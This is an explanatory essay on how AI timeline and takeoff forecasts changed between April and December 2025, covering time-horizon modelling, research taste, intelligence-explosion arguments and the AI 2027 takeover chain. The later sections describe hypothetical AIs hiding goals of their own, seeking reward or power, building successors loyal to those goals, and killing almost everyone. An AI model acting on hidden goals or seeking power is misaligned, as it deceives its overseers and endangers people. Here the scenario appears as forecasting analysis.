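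Greenblatt wrote that analysis, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), after OpenAI released GPT-5. He had thought AI might advance extremely fast in 2025, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, horizons had doubled about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. He expected them to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He cut his chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but his chance by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

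Progress had sped up, but less than the shortest forecasts required. Kokotajlo still expected more acceleration than Greenblatt did. He gave about a 35% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings at least twice as fast as Greenblatt's trend before AIs could reliably do month-long tasks. Greenblatt put the chance at 10 or 15%.

Lifland's changes came more from the modelling. In July he moved his date to 2033 because of the corrections to the April model and evidence of "downlift", the possibility that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 after seeing early results from the new model.

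### Where the five years came from

The new model's median run, with Lifland's parameters, reached a Superhuman Coder in December 2031. That is five years later than the April model's superexponential run and a little over three years later than its exponential run. The AI Futures Project explained the five-year difference, because the new model's median run also uses superexponential growth:

| Change to the model | Delay |
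|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |

The comparison starts from the original April model, so it includes mistakes that Johnson and titotal had already helped to find. Those mistakes are part of the two-year item, which combines the correction for diminishing returns with lower estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The bug accounts for about half of the reduction in those estimates, and the rest comes from a more cautious way of filling in the values between existing AI and a Superhuman Coder.

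The April model estimated the research speedup from AIs weaker than a Superhuman Coder using their *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It assumed that an AI halfway to a Superhuman Coder on a logarithmic scale of effective compute was also halfway on a logarithmic scale of research speedup. In the new model, that AI provides less of the Superhuman Coder's speedup. This matters a lot because an early speedup brings forward every later improvement.

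One year of the delay comes from new projections of slower growth at the leading company. AI companies can't keep buying chips and hiring researchers at recent rates, because they will eventually run into limits on investment, chip production, energy and the supply of qualified people. The same slowdown is why the forecasts spread some probability far into later years.

The last year of the delay comes from modelling experiments separately from labour. In the April model, software progress depended only on labour, so more coders meant proportionally more progress. But an AI that can instantly write the code for any experiment still has to wait for chips to run it. Lifland recalled that in the new model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up software research only about 15-fold unless the company also got better at choosing experiments.

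Very little of the five-year delay came from disappointing AI progress. The clearest example is the 0.6 years of the first item that the AI Futures Project added because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than its April parameters predicted. Even that figure leaves out the good results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level. The project wrote that improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

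Data for the whole year support them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the 50% time horizon doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, faster than the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed. This is consistent with the slower growth of the 80% horizon, since a model can improve on tasks it sometimes completes without becoming reliable enough to complete them 80% of the time.

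Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own forecasts moved less than the model's because they had never fully trusted the model. Between April and November, Lifland's median for AGI moved back four years and Kokotajlo's about two. Lifland was glad, in hindsight, that his April date for a Superhuman Coder was later than the model's. He made a smaller allowance for hidden mistakes in the new model because he had tested it more thoroughly, but he also allowed for companies running short of good training data.

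### The model still depends on how time horizons grow

The December model replaced much of the April model but kept METR's time horizons as its main guide to when AI will automate coding. It measures growth in time horizons against effective compute instead of the calendar, so it can allow for slower spending or faster research. It also keeps the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed fraction of the effort of the one before, with effort measured in tenfold increases in effective compute. Lifland's median for that fraction was 0.92, up from 0.9 in April.

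Small changes to this number have large effects. At 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the effort of the first doubling. At 0.95 it takes 20 times the effort, and at 1 it never happens. In *A simpler AI timelines model*, which METR published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa found that changing this number alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the number precisely.

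Lifland had set the parameter mostly by judgement. He estimated how hard various jumps in time horizon would be relative to one another before checking what his answers implied for the parameter, then looked for a curve that roughly matched. He also gave some weight to fitting past data. On AXRP, Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could make an equally good case for a curve that fits the same data but reaches an infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on.

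In the AI Futures Project's announcement of the model, Kokotajlo wrote that switching from superexponential to exponential growth, using his own parameters, moved his forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. If he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling about every four months, as they had recently, the forecast was 2030. Forecasters who reject superexponential growth can therefore still get an early date if they expect the recent pace to last.

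He doubted that it would. He thought companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. He expected that expansion to slow once reinforcement learning took up most of their training computation. He considered it plausible, though unlikely, that the recent speedup was the start of the final rise to infinite horizons.

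### METR's simpler model

Kwa's own model does without time horizons and has eight parameters instead of 33. It goes directly from AI progress to the share of AI research that AI can automate. Its central equation gives the rate at which software improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, S′ is how fast it grows, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, people can focus on the rest and finish the work twice as fast, or 100 times as fast if AI does 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. As software and computing power improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve, which increases effective labour and speeds up the next improvement.

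Kwa made several assumptions that should delay automation. In the model, AI never automates quite all of the research, and people always have to do the rest. The model doesn't use time horizons, so they can't shoot up to infinity. Kwa assumed AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly. Human labour doubles every year until 2029, then grows by 10% a year.

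The median run still reached 99% automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, AI research was going 300 to 3,000 times as fast in most runs. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it down.

The result suggests that a forecast of largely automated AI research in the early 2030s doesn't depend on accelerating time horizons. But it isn't independent confirmation of the December model. Kwa's model took about 15 hours to build, and its parameters are based on educated guesses, partly taken from other forecasts. It also has its own uncertain parameter, the progress AI needs to go from doing 50% of the research to doing 73%, which Kwa puts between about a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold gain in effective compute. Checking the model against the past probably isn't feasible, because AI automated very little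 research before 2025.

### Kokotajlo's doubts about the measurements

Even if forecasters agreed on a curve, they would still have to decide what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo didn't know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. He also noted that METR's longer tasks tended to have more skilled human testers, which makes them hard to compare with the shorter ones. And because of how METR fits its curves, a model that improves on some tasks can occasionally get a shorter horizon. He guessed that these flaws made little difference in practice.

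He was more worried that METR would more or less give up measuring by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to create and to test on people. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady growth from the start of a sudden rise. By the time Lifland spoke to AXRP, he considered METR's set of tasks basically saturated.

Kokotajlo would have preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. If researchers had measured coding uplift every six months for several years, he could have estimated when AI would make every engineer ten times as productive. That data didn't exist, and METR was finding uplift hard to measure because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. In its 2026 forecasts, the AI Futures Project nevertheless began using uplift and company revenue, alongside time horizons, to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive.

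## December 2025: does automated research still lead to an intelligence explosion?

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives nine months after AI automates coding. The December 2025 model starts that period up to five years later and makes it longer. The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion is still in the model, but in the median case it is too weak to keep accelerating on its own, so superintelligence takes years instead of months. The model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as April's median of about a year.

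### How the April model worked

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland divided takeoff into the gaps between milestones, from Superhuman Coder to superintelligence. For each gap, they estimated how long the company's human researchers would need to cross it without AI, then how much AI would speed up the work. Lifland gave AXRP a rough example from memory. If humans would need three years to get from a Superhuman Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a Superhuman Coder makes research five times as fast, crossing the gap would take about seven months. In the simulation, the speedup also grew during each gap, from its value at one milestone to its value at the next.

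This method avoided the timelines model's mistake about diminishing returns, because it compared humans and AIs at the same stage of research.

The weak point was the estimates of human research time. The authors could draw on surveys for the speedups, with questions such as how much slower research would be with a tenth of the computing power for experiments. They found it much harder to ask anyone how long unaided humans would take to get from one kind of superhuman AI to the next. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the gaps, and Lifland roughly extrapolated from them to the others. The authors then used their estimate for the gap from SC to SAR to work out how quickly further improvements would get harder to find.

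April's model also kept the company's supply of chips fixed, which pushed its forecasts towards extremes. If better software alone could keep the loop accelerating, superintelligence came very soon. If it couldn't, the company had no new chips to make up the shortfall.

### The three stages of the December model

The AI Futures Project divides the new model into three stages, although the same equations apply throughout. In the first stage AI automates coding, in the second it automates research taste, and in the third it improves itself without human help.

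The coding stage lasts until the Automated Coder arrives, so its length depends mostly on effective compute and time horizons. AI speeds up this stage a little by taking over more and more coding tasks, but the tasks left to humans hold up the others, and extra coders bring diminishing returns. A reader who had discussed the model with Lifland explained this in the forum comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). With the default settings, 100 times as many coders are about as good as the same coders working ten times as fast.

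The shortage of computing power for experiments is a more serious limit. The authors estimated that it caps the speedup from coding alone at 15-fold, but they were very unsure, and the reader's summary gave their 90% range as 2 to 201. Automating all coding would do little more than double the pace of research at the low end, while at the high end it could accelerate research enormously before AI had any research taste.

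Better research taste compensates for the shortage of computing power by making each experiment more valuable. Lifland told AXRP that if a company's research taste becomes five times as good, the company gets five times as much value from the same computing power. On the model's scale, the median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. An AI's taste rises as effective compute grows, and the AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers, then faster once AI chooses all the experiments.

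The taste stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is shorter if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good taste when the Automated Coder arrives, or if its taste improves quickly. Kokotajlo checked the model's starting level of taste against his own expectations. With his parameters, AI has the effect of making coders about ten times as fast by May 2030, and its taste at that point matches the median company researcher's. He thought that sounded about right.

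In the self-improvement stage, human researchers no longer contribute. Further gains in coding matter less and less because experiments are still limited by the supply of chips. In some runs, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration dies down and the company needs more chips to reach superintelligence. The model tracks AI's research ability and converts it only very roughly into the general abilities that define TED-AI and superintelligence, which adds uncertainty to every forecast of how long takeoff lasts.

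### When better taste is enough by itself

The fastest runs usually contain a *taste-only singularity*, in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. Better taste leads to more efficient software, which makes AI more capable, which gives it better taste. At the same time, the company uses up the easy improvements. For the loop to accelerate, taste must improve faster than ideas get harder to find. In symbols:

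m > β

Both numbers describe a tenfold gain in software efficiency. The gain multiplies AI's research taste by 10^m, but to achieve it the company must multiply its total research to date by 10^β. In Lifland's median case, m is about 0.25 and β is about 0.32, so a tenfold gain makes taste about 1.8 times as good but requires slightly more than doubling the company's total research. Taste therefore improves by a slightly smaller factor than total research must grow.

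The AI Futures Project uses a single number, b, to show how much this matters. It measures progress in doublings of AI's uplift to software research, and b is the length of each doubling relative to the one before. Doublings get shorter if b is below 1 and longer if it is above 1. The formula is:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In Lifland's median case, each doubling takes about 2.4 times as much research as the one before. AIs are doing research twice as fast by then, so the doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the previous one (2.4 ÷ 2). In the April model, b was about 0.7, so each doubling took only 1.4 times as much research as the one before.

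The difference between 0.7 and 1.2 grows with every doubling. If the first one takes a time T, the total time is:

| Total uplift gained | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (one doubling) | T | T | T |
| 32-fold (five doublings) | 2.8T | 5T | 7.4T |
| About 1,000-fold (ten doublings) | 3.2T | 10T | 26T |

If the first doubling takes three months and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about ten months at b = 0.7 and six and a half years at b = 1.2. At b = 0.7, even infinitely many doublings would take only 3.3 times as long as the first. AI would reach the limits of intelligence before then. The calculation ignores those limits, but the AI Futures Project found that they usually make little difference before superintelligence.

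The value of b varies very widely around its median of 1.2. In 38% of the model's runs it is below 1, which produces a taste-only singularity, and in 17% it is below 0.7, which makes the loop stronger than in April's median case. The median case is also fairly close to the threshold. If β stayed the same, m would have to be only 27% larger to bring b down to 1, but about 2.6 times as large to bring it down to 0.7. A modest error in Lifland's estimates could therefore restore the taste-only singularity to the median case, but only a large one could restore April's explosion.

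### Where the new estimate came from

The AI Futures Project calculates b from how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, how fast AI's taste improves, and how fast ideas get harder to find. It traced most of the change since April to a lower estimate of how fast taste improves. April's model already included an explicit figure for the gap between top and median researchers. The new estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find is fairly favourable to an intelligence explosion.

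No one had tracked AI's research taste over time, so AI Futures looked at how quickly AIs had passed through the human range at other skills and assumed research taste would improve at a similar pace. It took the width of the human range mostly from surveys. To estimate β, it started the simulation in the 2010s and chose a value that matched AI's actual progress.

This is better evidence than April's guess about how long unaided humans would take, but it is still indirect. Lifland told AXRP that how fast AI's taste improves is the most important parameter for a fast explosion, and that essentially nobody had studied it, at least in public. He suggested testing how well AIs predict experimental results.

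The model also has to extend its scale of taste far beyond any human. The reader who summarised the model pointed out that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have ideas about 50 times as good, and had no idea whether that was realistic. One of the authors replied that the model limits taste, so growth is slower than this in practice. The author also cited a survey in which the scale held up fairly well among human researchers, but warned that the survey had only 12 responses and deserved "a huge grain of salt". Even a much larger survey of humans couldn't show whether the scale works for a superintelligence.

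Another commenter mentioned studies suggesting that AIs from about a year earlier already had the research taste of a doctoral student at a top university. That might mean the taste stage would be short, but b depends on how quickly taste improves, which a measurement at one point in time doesn't show.

### Why takeoff in the model is faster than b suggests

The calculation of b assumes that the company never gets more chips or improves at coding. In the full model it does both, and a small improvement is enough to cancel the slowdown. At b = 1.2, each doubling takes 2.4 times as much research as the one before. Suppose that, with each doubling, the company can also run 1.2 times as many experiments. Research is then 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 times as fast, so every doubling takes as long as the last. If the company adds experiments faster than that, the doublings get shorter.

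Unlike a taste-only singularity, this kind of acceleration depends on a steady supply of new chips, so the expected slowdown in the growth of computing power would weaken it if takeoff started late.

Because the supply of chips can grow in the December model, it gives lower probabilities than April's to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. Many runs reach superintelligence quickly without a taste-only singularity. According to the reader's summary, the median run with Lifland's parameters takes five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence.

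In the model, an early takeoff will also probably be fast. Among the runs that reach a Superhuman Coder in 2027, 35% have a lower b than the April model's median case, about twice the share among all runs. If AI gains a lot from each increase in effective compute, it automates coding sooner and then improves faster. The authors also assumed that AIs which get better at coding quickly tend to get better at research taste quickly. AI 2027's early start and rapid explosion are each unlikely in the December model, but either one makes the other more likely.

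### How fast the forecasters expect takeoff to be

Lifland and Kokotajlo both expected a faster takeoff than the model did. Lifland published these probabilities for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence:

| | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with Lifland's parameters | 26% | 43% |
| Lifland's own view | 30% | 60% |

On AXRP he gave a median takeoff length of about two years, with a 20% chance that it would last more than about ten. His median dates for an Automated Coder and superintelligence were about four years apart, at roughly 2032 and 2036. The two figures differ because, with such long tails, the gap between the median dates isn't the median time between the milestones.

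Lifland made a bigger adjustment to the three-year figure because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. He thought this automation would take longer to get started than software research but could make a substantial difference after a year or so. It would matter most when taste alone wasn't enough for an intelligence explosion, because the extra chips could still bring superintelligence within three years.

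He also thought that a company with almost unlimited AI labour would change what it worked on, since it could choose research that needs a lot of thinking and few experiments. The model assumes that research keeps needing chips in the same way. He expected that any undiscovered mistakes in the model would, on average, mean a slower takeoff than it predicts, but he thought the reasons for expecting a faster one were stronger.

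Kokotajlo started from the model's results with his own parameters, then moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He published the result as a chart that he said he had "just eyeballed". In the reader's summary, his median for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was a year and a half.

He trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He still considered it the best model of an intelligence explosion, but thought hardly anyone had studied the subject. He expected little useful evidence in the following year and thought how to model takeoff mattered more than the exact value of any parameter. In particular, he wanted to reexamine the assumption that computing power for experiments would be the main bottleneck. Some steps have to happen one after another, and more chips might not make them faster.

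He thought the known weaknesses of AI were less likely to prevent an explosion. Two seemed serious to him: AIs don't keep learning from experience as people do, and they need far more data. But he thought it quite plausible that much larger versions of existing systems could automate all or nearly all AI research anyway. A company could make up for the weaknesses by pooling what its agents learned and updating its models regularly. Once research had sped up, the automated researchers would soon find better methods.

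### Would a later takeoff be slower?

Kokotajlo also doubted the model's prediction that a later takeoff would be slower. In the forum comments, one of the authors suggested that this was mainly because computing power would be growing more slowly by then, and tested the idea by delaying the Automated Coder in two ways. Making time horizons grow almost exponentially moved the Automated Coder to January 2040 and superintelligence to March 2044. Starting with a slower doubling time instead moved them to December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases, so its start date seemed to matter more than the cause of the delay. The author later added that the settings could also affect takeoff by changing how efficiently AI coded at the start of it, but guessed that this mattered less.

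Part of Kokotajlo expected a late takeoff to be extremely fast because of a different effect, although he wanted to think about it more. By then, companies would have accumulated vast numbers of chips. He also thought that the first methods to automate research might waste a lot of computing power. If so, the AIs could make huge gains by finding more efficient methods, and would have plenty of chips to run them on.

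Both effects could be real, since a company can have an enormous stock of chips that grows slowly. Nobody has shown which would be stronger. If Kokotajlo is right, a delay would give people more time to prepare for automated research but less time to react once it arrived.

### Ramez Naam's case against a runaway loop

The most detailed challenge in 2026 to the idea of an intelligence explosion came from the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam (2026) asked whether *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, would run away even if it needed no human help. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

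The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, later summarised its main arguments. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued that:

- data from OpenAI show AI automating only short pieces of the research process
- each improvement in AI speeds up research by less than the one before
- faster progress requires exponentially more money and computing power
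- there is no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating.

The OpenAI data are evidence about when AI will automate research, but they don't show what would happen afterwards. The December model's self-improvement stage begins only when AI can do all the research.

The claim about acceleration has become harder to defend since Naam made it. In November, METR estimated that AI had caused most of a measured acceleration at Anthropic, although Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely, accept that progress has sped up. Smith reports that they found each unit of progress becoming more expensive and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

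Naam's case therefore rests mainly on diminishing returns, which the December model already includes as β. In the model's median case, Lifland agrees with Naam that better research taste can't keep the loop accelerating by itself, but they differ on how far short it falls. Lifland's median m is about 0.8 times β, so the loop would have to be about 1.3 times as strong to reach the threshold. If Naam's estimate refers to the same ratio of m to β, he puts it between 0.1 and 0.2. Even at 0.2, each doubling of uplift would take 16 times as long as the last, and nearly all further acceleration would have to come from new chips.

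That comparison is only approximate. METR (2026) warned in a July research note that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things, which has caused a lot of confusion. A loop that includes only software is much weaker than one that also includes chip factories.

Other researchers estimate that the software loop is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measured roughly by the number of human researchers. It finds that software has probably improved faster. In Forethought's model, AI progress would therefore accelerate after full automation even without new chips, and might produce dramatically better AIs within months. The AI Futures Project takes a different approach because it expects any software-driven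 explosion to come mainly from better research taste. Forethought puts the loop above the threshold, Lifland's median is slightly below it, and Naam puts it far below. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

The best reply to him is that growth can become explosive even if each field of research faces diminishing returns, as long as the feedback loops are strong enough together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled several fields of research that help one another, along with an economy in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI did all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years.

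The reply works because Naam's argument is strongest against software improving itself on a fixed supply of chips. The reply also supports Lifland's reason for expecting superintelligence within a few years even without a taste-only singularity. But six years is much longer than the nine months in AI 2027. Davidson and his colleagues make a good case that an explosion is possible, but not that it would end before anyone could react.

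The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects faster progress. According to Smith, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AIs went from struggling with simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. In both fields, AIs can check their answers and practise thousands of times. He adds that they already work about ten times as fast as people. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) stands by his forecast of superintelligence by 2030, even though he has long argued that AIs are less productive because they learn poorly.

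The comparison with mathematics supports the claim that AI could soon match the best human researchers. It is less helpful for predicting how fast progress would be afterward. An AI can often check a proof with little computing power, but it may need thousands of chips to test a new training method.

The time needed to train and test each new AI could also limit an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. At b = 0.7, if the first doubling takes three months, the tenth takes less than four days. If each new AI took several weeks to build, doubling times couldn't keep shrinking like that unless each generation brought several doublings. Kokotajlo has a similar worry about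 steps that have to happen one after another.

Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Smith wrote that AI would probably soon be far better than humans at most things, with or without an intelligence explosion. If Naam is right, superintelligence could still follow automated research, but people would have much more time between the two.

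## December 2025: what the update says and leaves out about takeover

The December 2025 model recalculates three of the eleven links in AI 2027's takeover chain: AI automates coding, it automates the rest of AI research, and superintelligence arrives. It does not cover the other eight, which involve things such as theft, hidden goals, government decisions, robots and killing. The April 2025 timelines and takeoff models did not cover them either.

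In this table, "never modelled" means that a link was in neither the April models nor the December one. The first row is an assumption behind the whole story.

| Part of the story | Status after December 2025 | Main support for it |
|---|---|---|
| One company has a large lead | Dropped: Kokotajlo expects a closer race | OpenAI's apparent lead in early 2024 |
| 1. China steals the best model | Never modelled | A separate security forecast |
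| 2. AI automates coding | Kept, but later | Time horizons |
| 3. AI automates the rest of AI research, and progress accelerates sharply | Automation kept, sharp acceleration weakened | Estimates of AI's research taste |
| 4. The AI hides goals of its own | Never modelled | A separate goals forecast |
| 5. Researchers find warning signs but no proof | Never modelled | The authors' judgement |
| 6. A committee votes to keep using the AI | Never modelled | The authors' judgement |
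| 7. The AI builds a superintelligent successor that serves its goals | Superintelligence kept, one-year takeoff weakened, successor's goals never modelled | The takeoff model, then the authors' judgement |
| 8. Governments, the military and the public rely on the successor | Never modelled | The authors' judgement |
| 9. A robot economy makes the AI less dependent on people | Never modelled | A rough estimate of how fast robot factories multiply |
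| 10. The American and Chinese AIs merge | Never modelled | The authors' judgement |
| 11. The merged AI kills almost everyone | Never modelled | The authors' judgement, with many of them near 50% |

### What Kokotajlo kept and dropped

The update kept the story's central idea that AI will automate the research that improves AI. It weakened the claim that superintelligence follows within about a year, but the AI Futures Project had always taken a slower takeoff seriously. During 2027 in the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming humans at everything. The project wrote in April that this could plausibly happen up to about five times as fast or as slowly. At the slow end it would take five years, about as long as takeoff lasts in the new model's median run.

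Kokotajlo kept much more of the story than the model covers. In the AI Futures Project's announcement of the model, he wrote that he still expected "basically the same sequence of events", perhaps taking a year or two longer. He expected minor differences, such as no company having as big a lead as OpenBrain has in the story.

He was describing his intuition, which he didn't fully trust. The model gave later dates, and he thought it was more likely to be right. In January 2026 his median for AGI was December 2030, about three years later than in the story. But he couldn't use the model to check his intuition about goals, governments or robots. On those links, readers of the update had only the authors' judgement, as in April.

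Removing OpenBrain's lead may change the story more than the word "minor" suggests. In AI 2027, the other American companies are three to nine months behind. By July 2027 they want regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side. A single committee can therefore decide whether the most dangerous AI stays in use. If three companies had equally capable AIs, a vote to stop using one would leave the other two running. Slowing down would then require a government order or an agreement between the companies.

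### Why the model gives no date for a takeover

In AI 2027 almost everyone dies in mid-2030, but that date did not come from a forecasting model. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast only the arrival of a Superhuman Coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the progress from there to superintelligence, and no further. In their table, the column for how long humans would need to reach the next milestone has "N/A" for superintelligence. None of the other three supplements on the AI Futures Project's research page forecasts a takeover date either.

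The last milestone in the December model is also superintelligence. After that, the model keeps calculating how AI's abilities grow until they approach the limits of intelligence, but it includes no later events. The missing takeover date therefore doesn't retract an earlier forecast, because there wasn't one.

The update makes the story's date much less likely. If Kokotajlo's median for AGI is December 2030, then he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AGI won't exist by the time of the killing in the story.

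Some headlines confused the date of superintelligence with the date of humanity's destruction. Inc's headline said Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, which is when superintelligence arrives in the story, two and a half years before the killing. The Guardian's said he had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". That was closer to the truth, since a later superintelligence would also mean a later takeover, but nobody had calculated an old or new date for the destruction. The misunderstandings that the AI Futures Project corrected in January 2026 were all about dates for AGI and the other milestones.

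Kokotajlo gave something like a takeover date in November 2020, when he thought there was about a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. The AI Futures Project counts this as a median for AGI in its history of his forecasts. This makes sense if humans lose control around the time AGI arrives, as they do in AI 2027. The killing of humans is a separate event that could come years later or never.

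A forecaster can have a median date only for something they think will probably happen eventually. Lifland thinks a misaligned AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, so he may not have a median date for extinction, whatever he expects about the arrival of superintelligence.

### The missing robots and factories

The December model can't be used to work out a new date for the killing, because it leaves out how fast robots and factories multiply. The story's gap of two and a half years between superintelligence and the killing depends on that speed. If the gap stayed the same, Lifland's median of about 2036 for superintelligence would put the killing in 2038 or 2039.

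The model also leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. The AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that the model therefore underestimates the probability of takeoffs shorter than ten years.

The omission also makes it impossible to tell how soon an AI could manage without people. In AI 2027, superintelligence comes first, and the robots follow in 2028 and 2029. If takeoff lasted five years, AIs well short of superintelligence would have time to automate a lot of manufacturing and chip production. Machines would then already be doing much of the physical work when superintelligence arrived, so it might not have to wait two and a half years before it could do without humans. A slower takeoff could therefore delay superintelligence but shorten the time between its arrival and the killing.

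### Goals and government decisions

The April supplement on goals is the closest the authors came to forecasting whether AI would be misaligned. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, sorted the goals that an AI like Agent-3 might have into six kinds. He, Larsen and Lifland each estimated how likely each kind was to feature prominently:

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
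| The developers' written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers really intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting rewarded, or scoring highly | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that tended to bring reward in training, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals at once. The estimates differ widely. Kokotajlo's estimate for reward is ten times Larsen's, and Lifland's estimate for the written specification is eight times Larsen's. The table also doesn't give a probability of takeover, because an AI with an unintended version of its specification might be slightly annoying or might want to get rid of everyone.

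Kokotajlo used a maze experiment to explain why an AI's goals are hard to predict. Researchers trained a small AI to find cheese, which they always put near the top right-hand corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the AI walked past it and headed for the corner. During training, going to the corner had worked as well as looking for cheese, so the researchers couldn't have told from the AI's scores which goal it was learning. Kokotajlo described predicting an AI's goals as "more an art than a science", if it was even that.

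Forecasters can extrapolate time horizons from several years of data, but they have no similar trend for AIs' goals. Lifland told AXRP that he had worked on a very simple model of alignment for the team's next scenario. In it, the chance that an AI turns out aligned depends on how much computing power the company devotes to alignment, relative to what it would use to develop AI at full speed, and on how well the company's leaders and safety researchers make decisions.

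He could imagine a fuller simulation that tracked the AI's goals, safety test results and the developers' beliefs step by step. But he doubted it would be very useful unless someone could estimate how likely a particular training process was to produce a misaligned AI, which he expected to be very hard.

The update leaves out government decisions partly by design, because the April timelines forecast assumed that nobody would slow AI down. That assumption is reasonable for forecasting how fast the technology could advance, but a forecast that makes it can't show how likely a committee is to vote for a slowdown.

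### The two chances that make up the risk

The effect of the update on the danger is easier to see if one splits the risk of takeover into two parts:

risk = P(S) × P(T | S)

The December update revised P(S), the chance that someone builds superintelligence by a given year. It gave no new estimate of P(T | S), the chance that a takeover eventually follows if someone does. That chance depends mostly on steps in the takeover story that nobody has modelled. The formula that combines the two probabilities ignores takeovers by weaker AIs.

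Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a forecaster moves superintelligence later but doesn't change the chance of takeover:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| P(S) in the old forecast | 40% | 90% |
| P(S) in the new forecast | 20% | 85% |
| P(T \| S) in both forecasts | 30% | 30% |
| Risk in the old forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Risk in the new forecast | 6% | 25.5% |

The delay halves the risk from superintelligence built by 2030, but barely changes the risk from superintelligence built by 2050. Over the longer period, a small change in P(T | S) matters more than the delay. A rise from 30% to 32% would cancel the delay's entire benefit by 2050. If people used the extra time well and P(T | S) fell to 20%, the risk by 2050 would be 17%.

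In December 2025, Kokotajlo's real forecast gave only a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050. After seeing the model's results, he kept his median but widened his forecast in both directions, with a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026. He added that he had private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his dates earlier within a few months. Lifland told AXRP he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Someone who accepted these numbers and thought takeover was likely after AGI would still have had good reason to worry about the next two years.

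Most of AI 2027's broader claims don't depend on the date. Only two of the eight takeaways in the AI Futures Project's summary are predictions about 2027. One is that AI may automate AI research by then, and the other is that no American AI project is on track to be secure against foreign governments by then. The summary also claims that an international race will lead companies to cut corners on safety, and that whoever fully controls superintelligence could seize total power. If these claims were right for 2027, they could easily still be right for 2035.

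### Would more time make takeover less likely?

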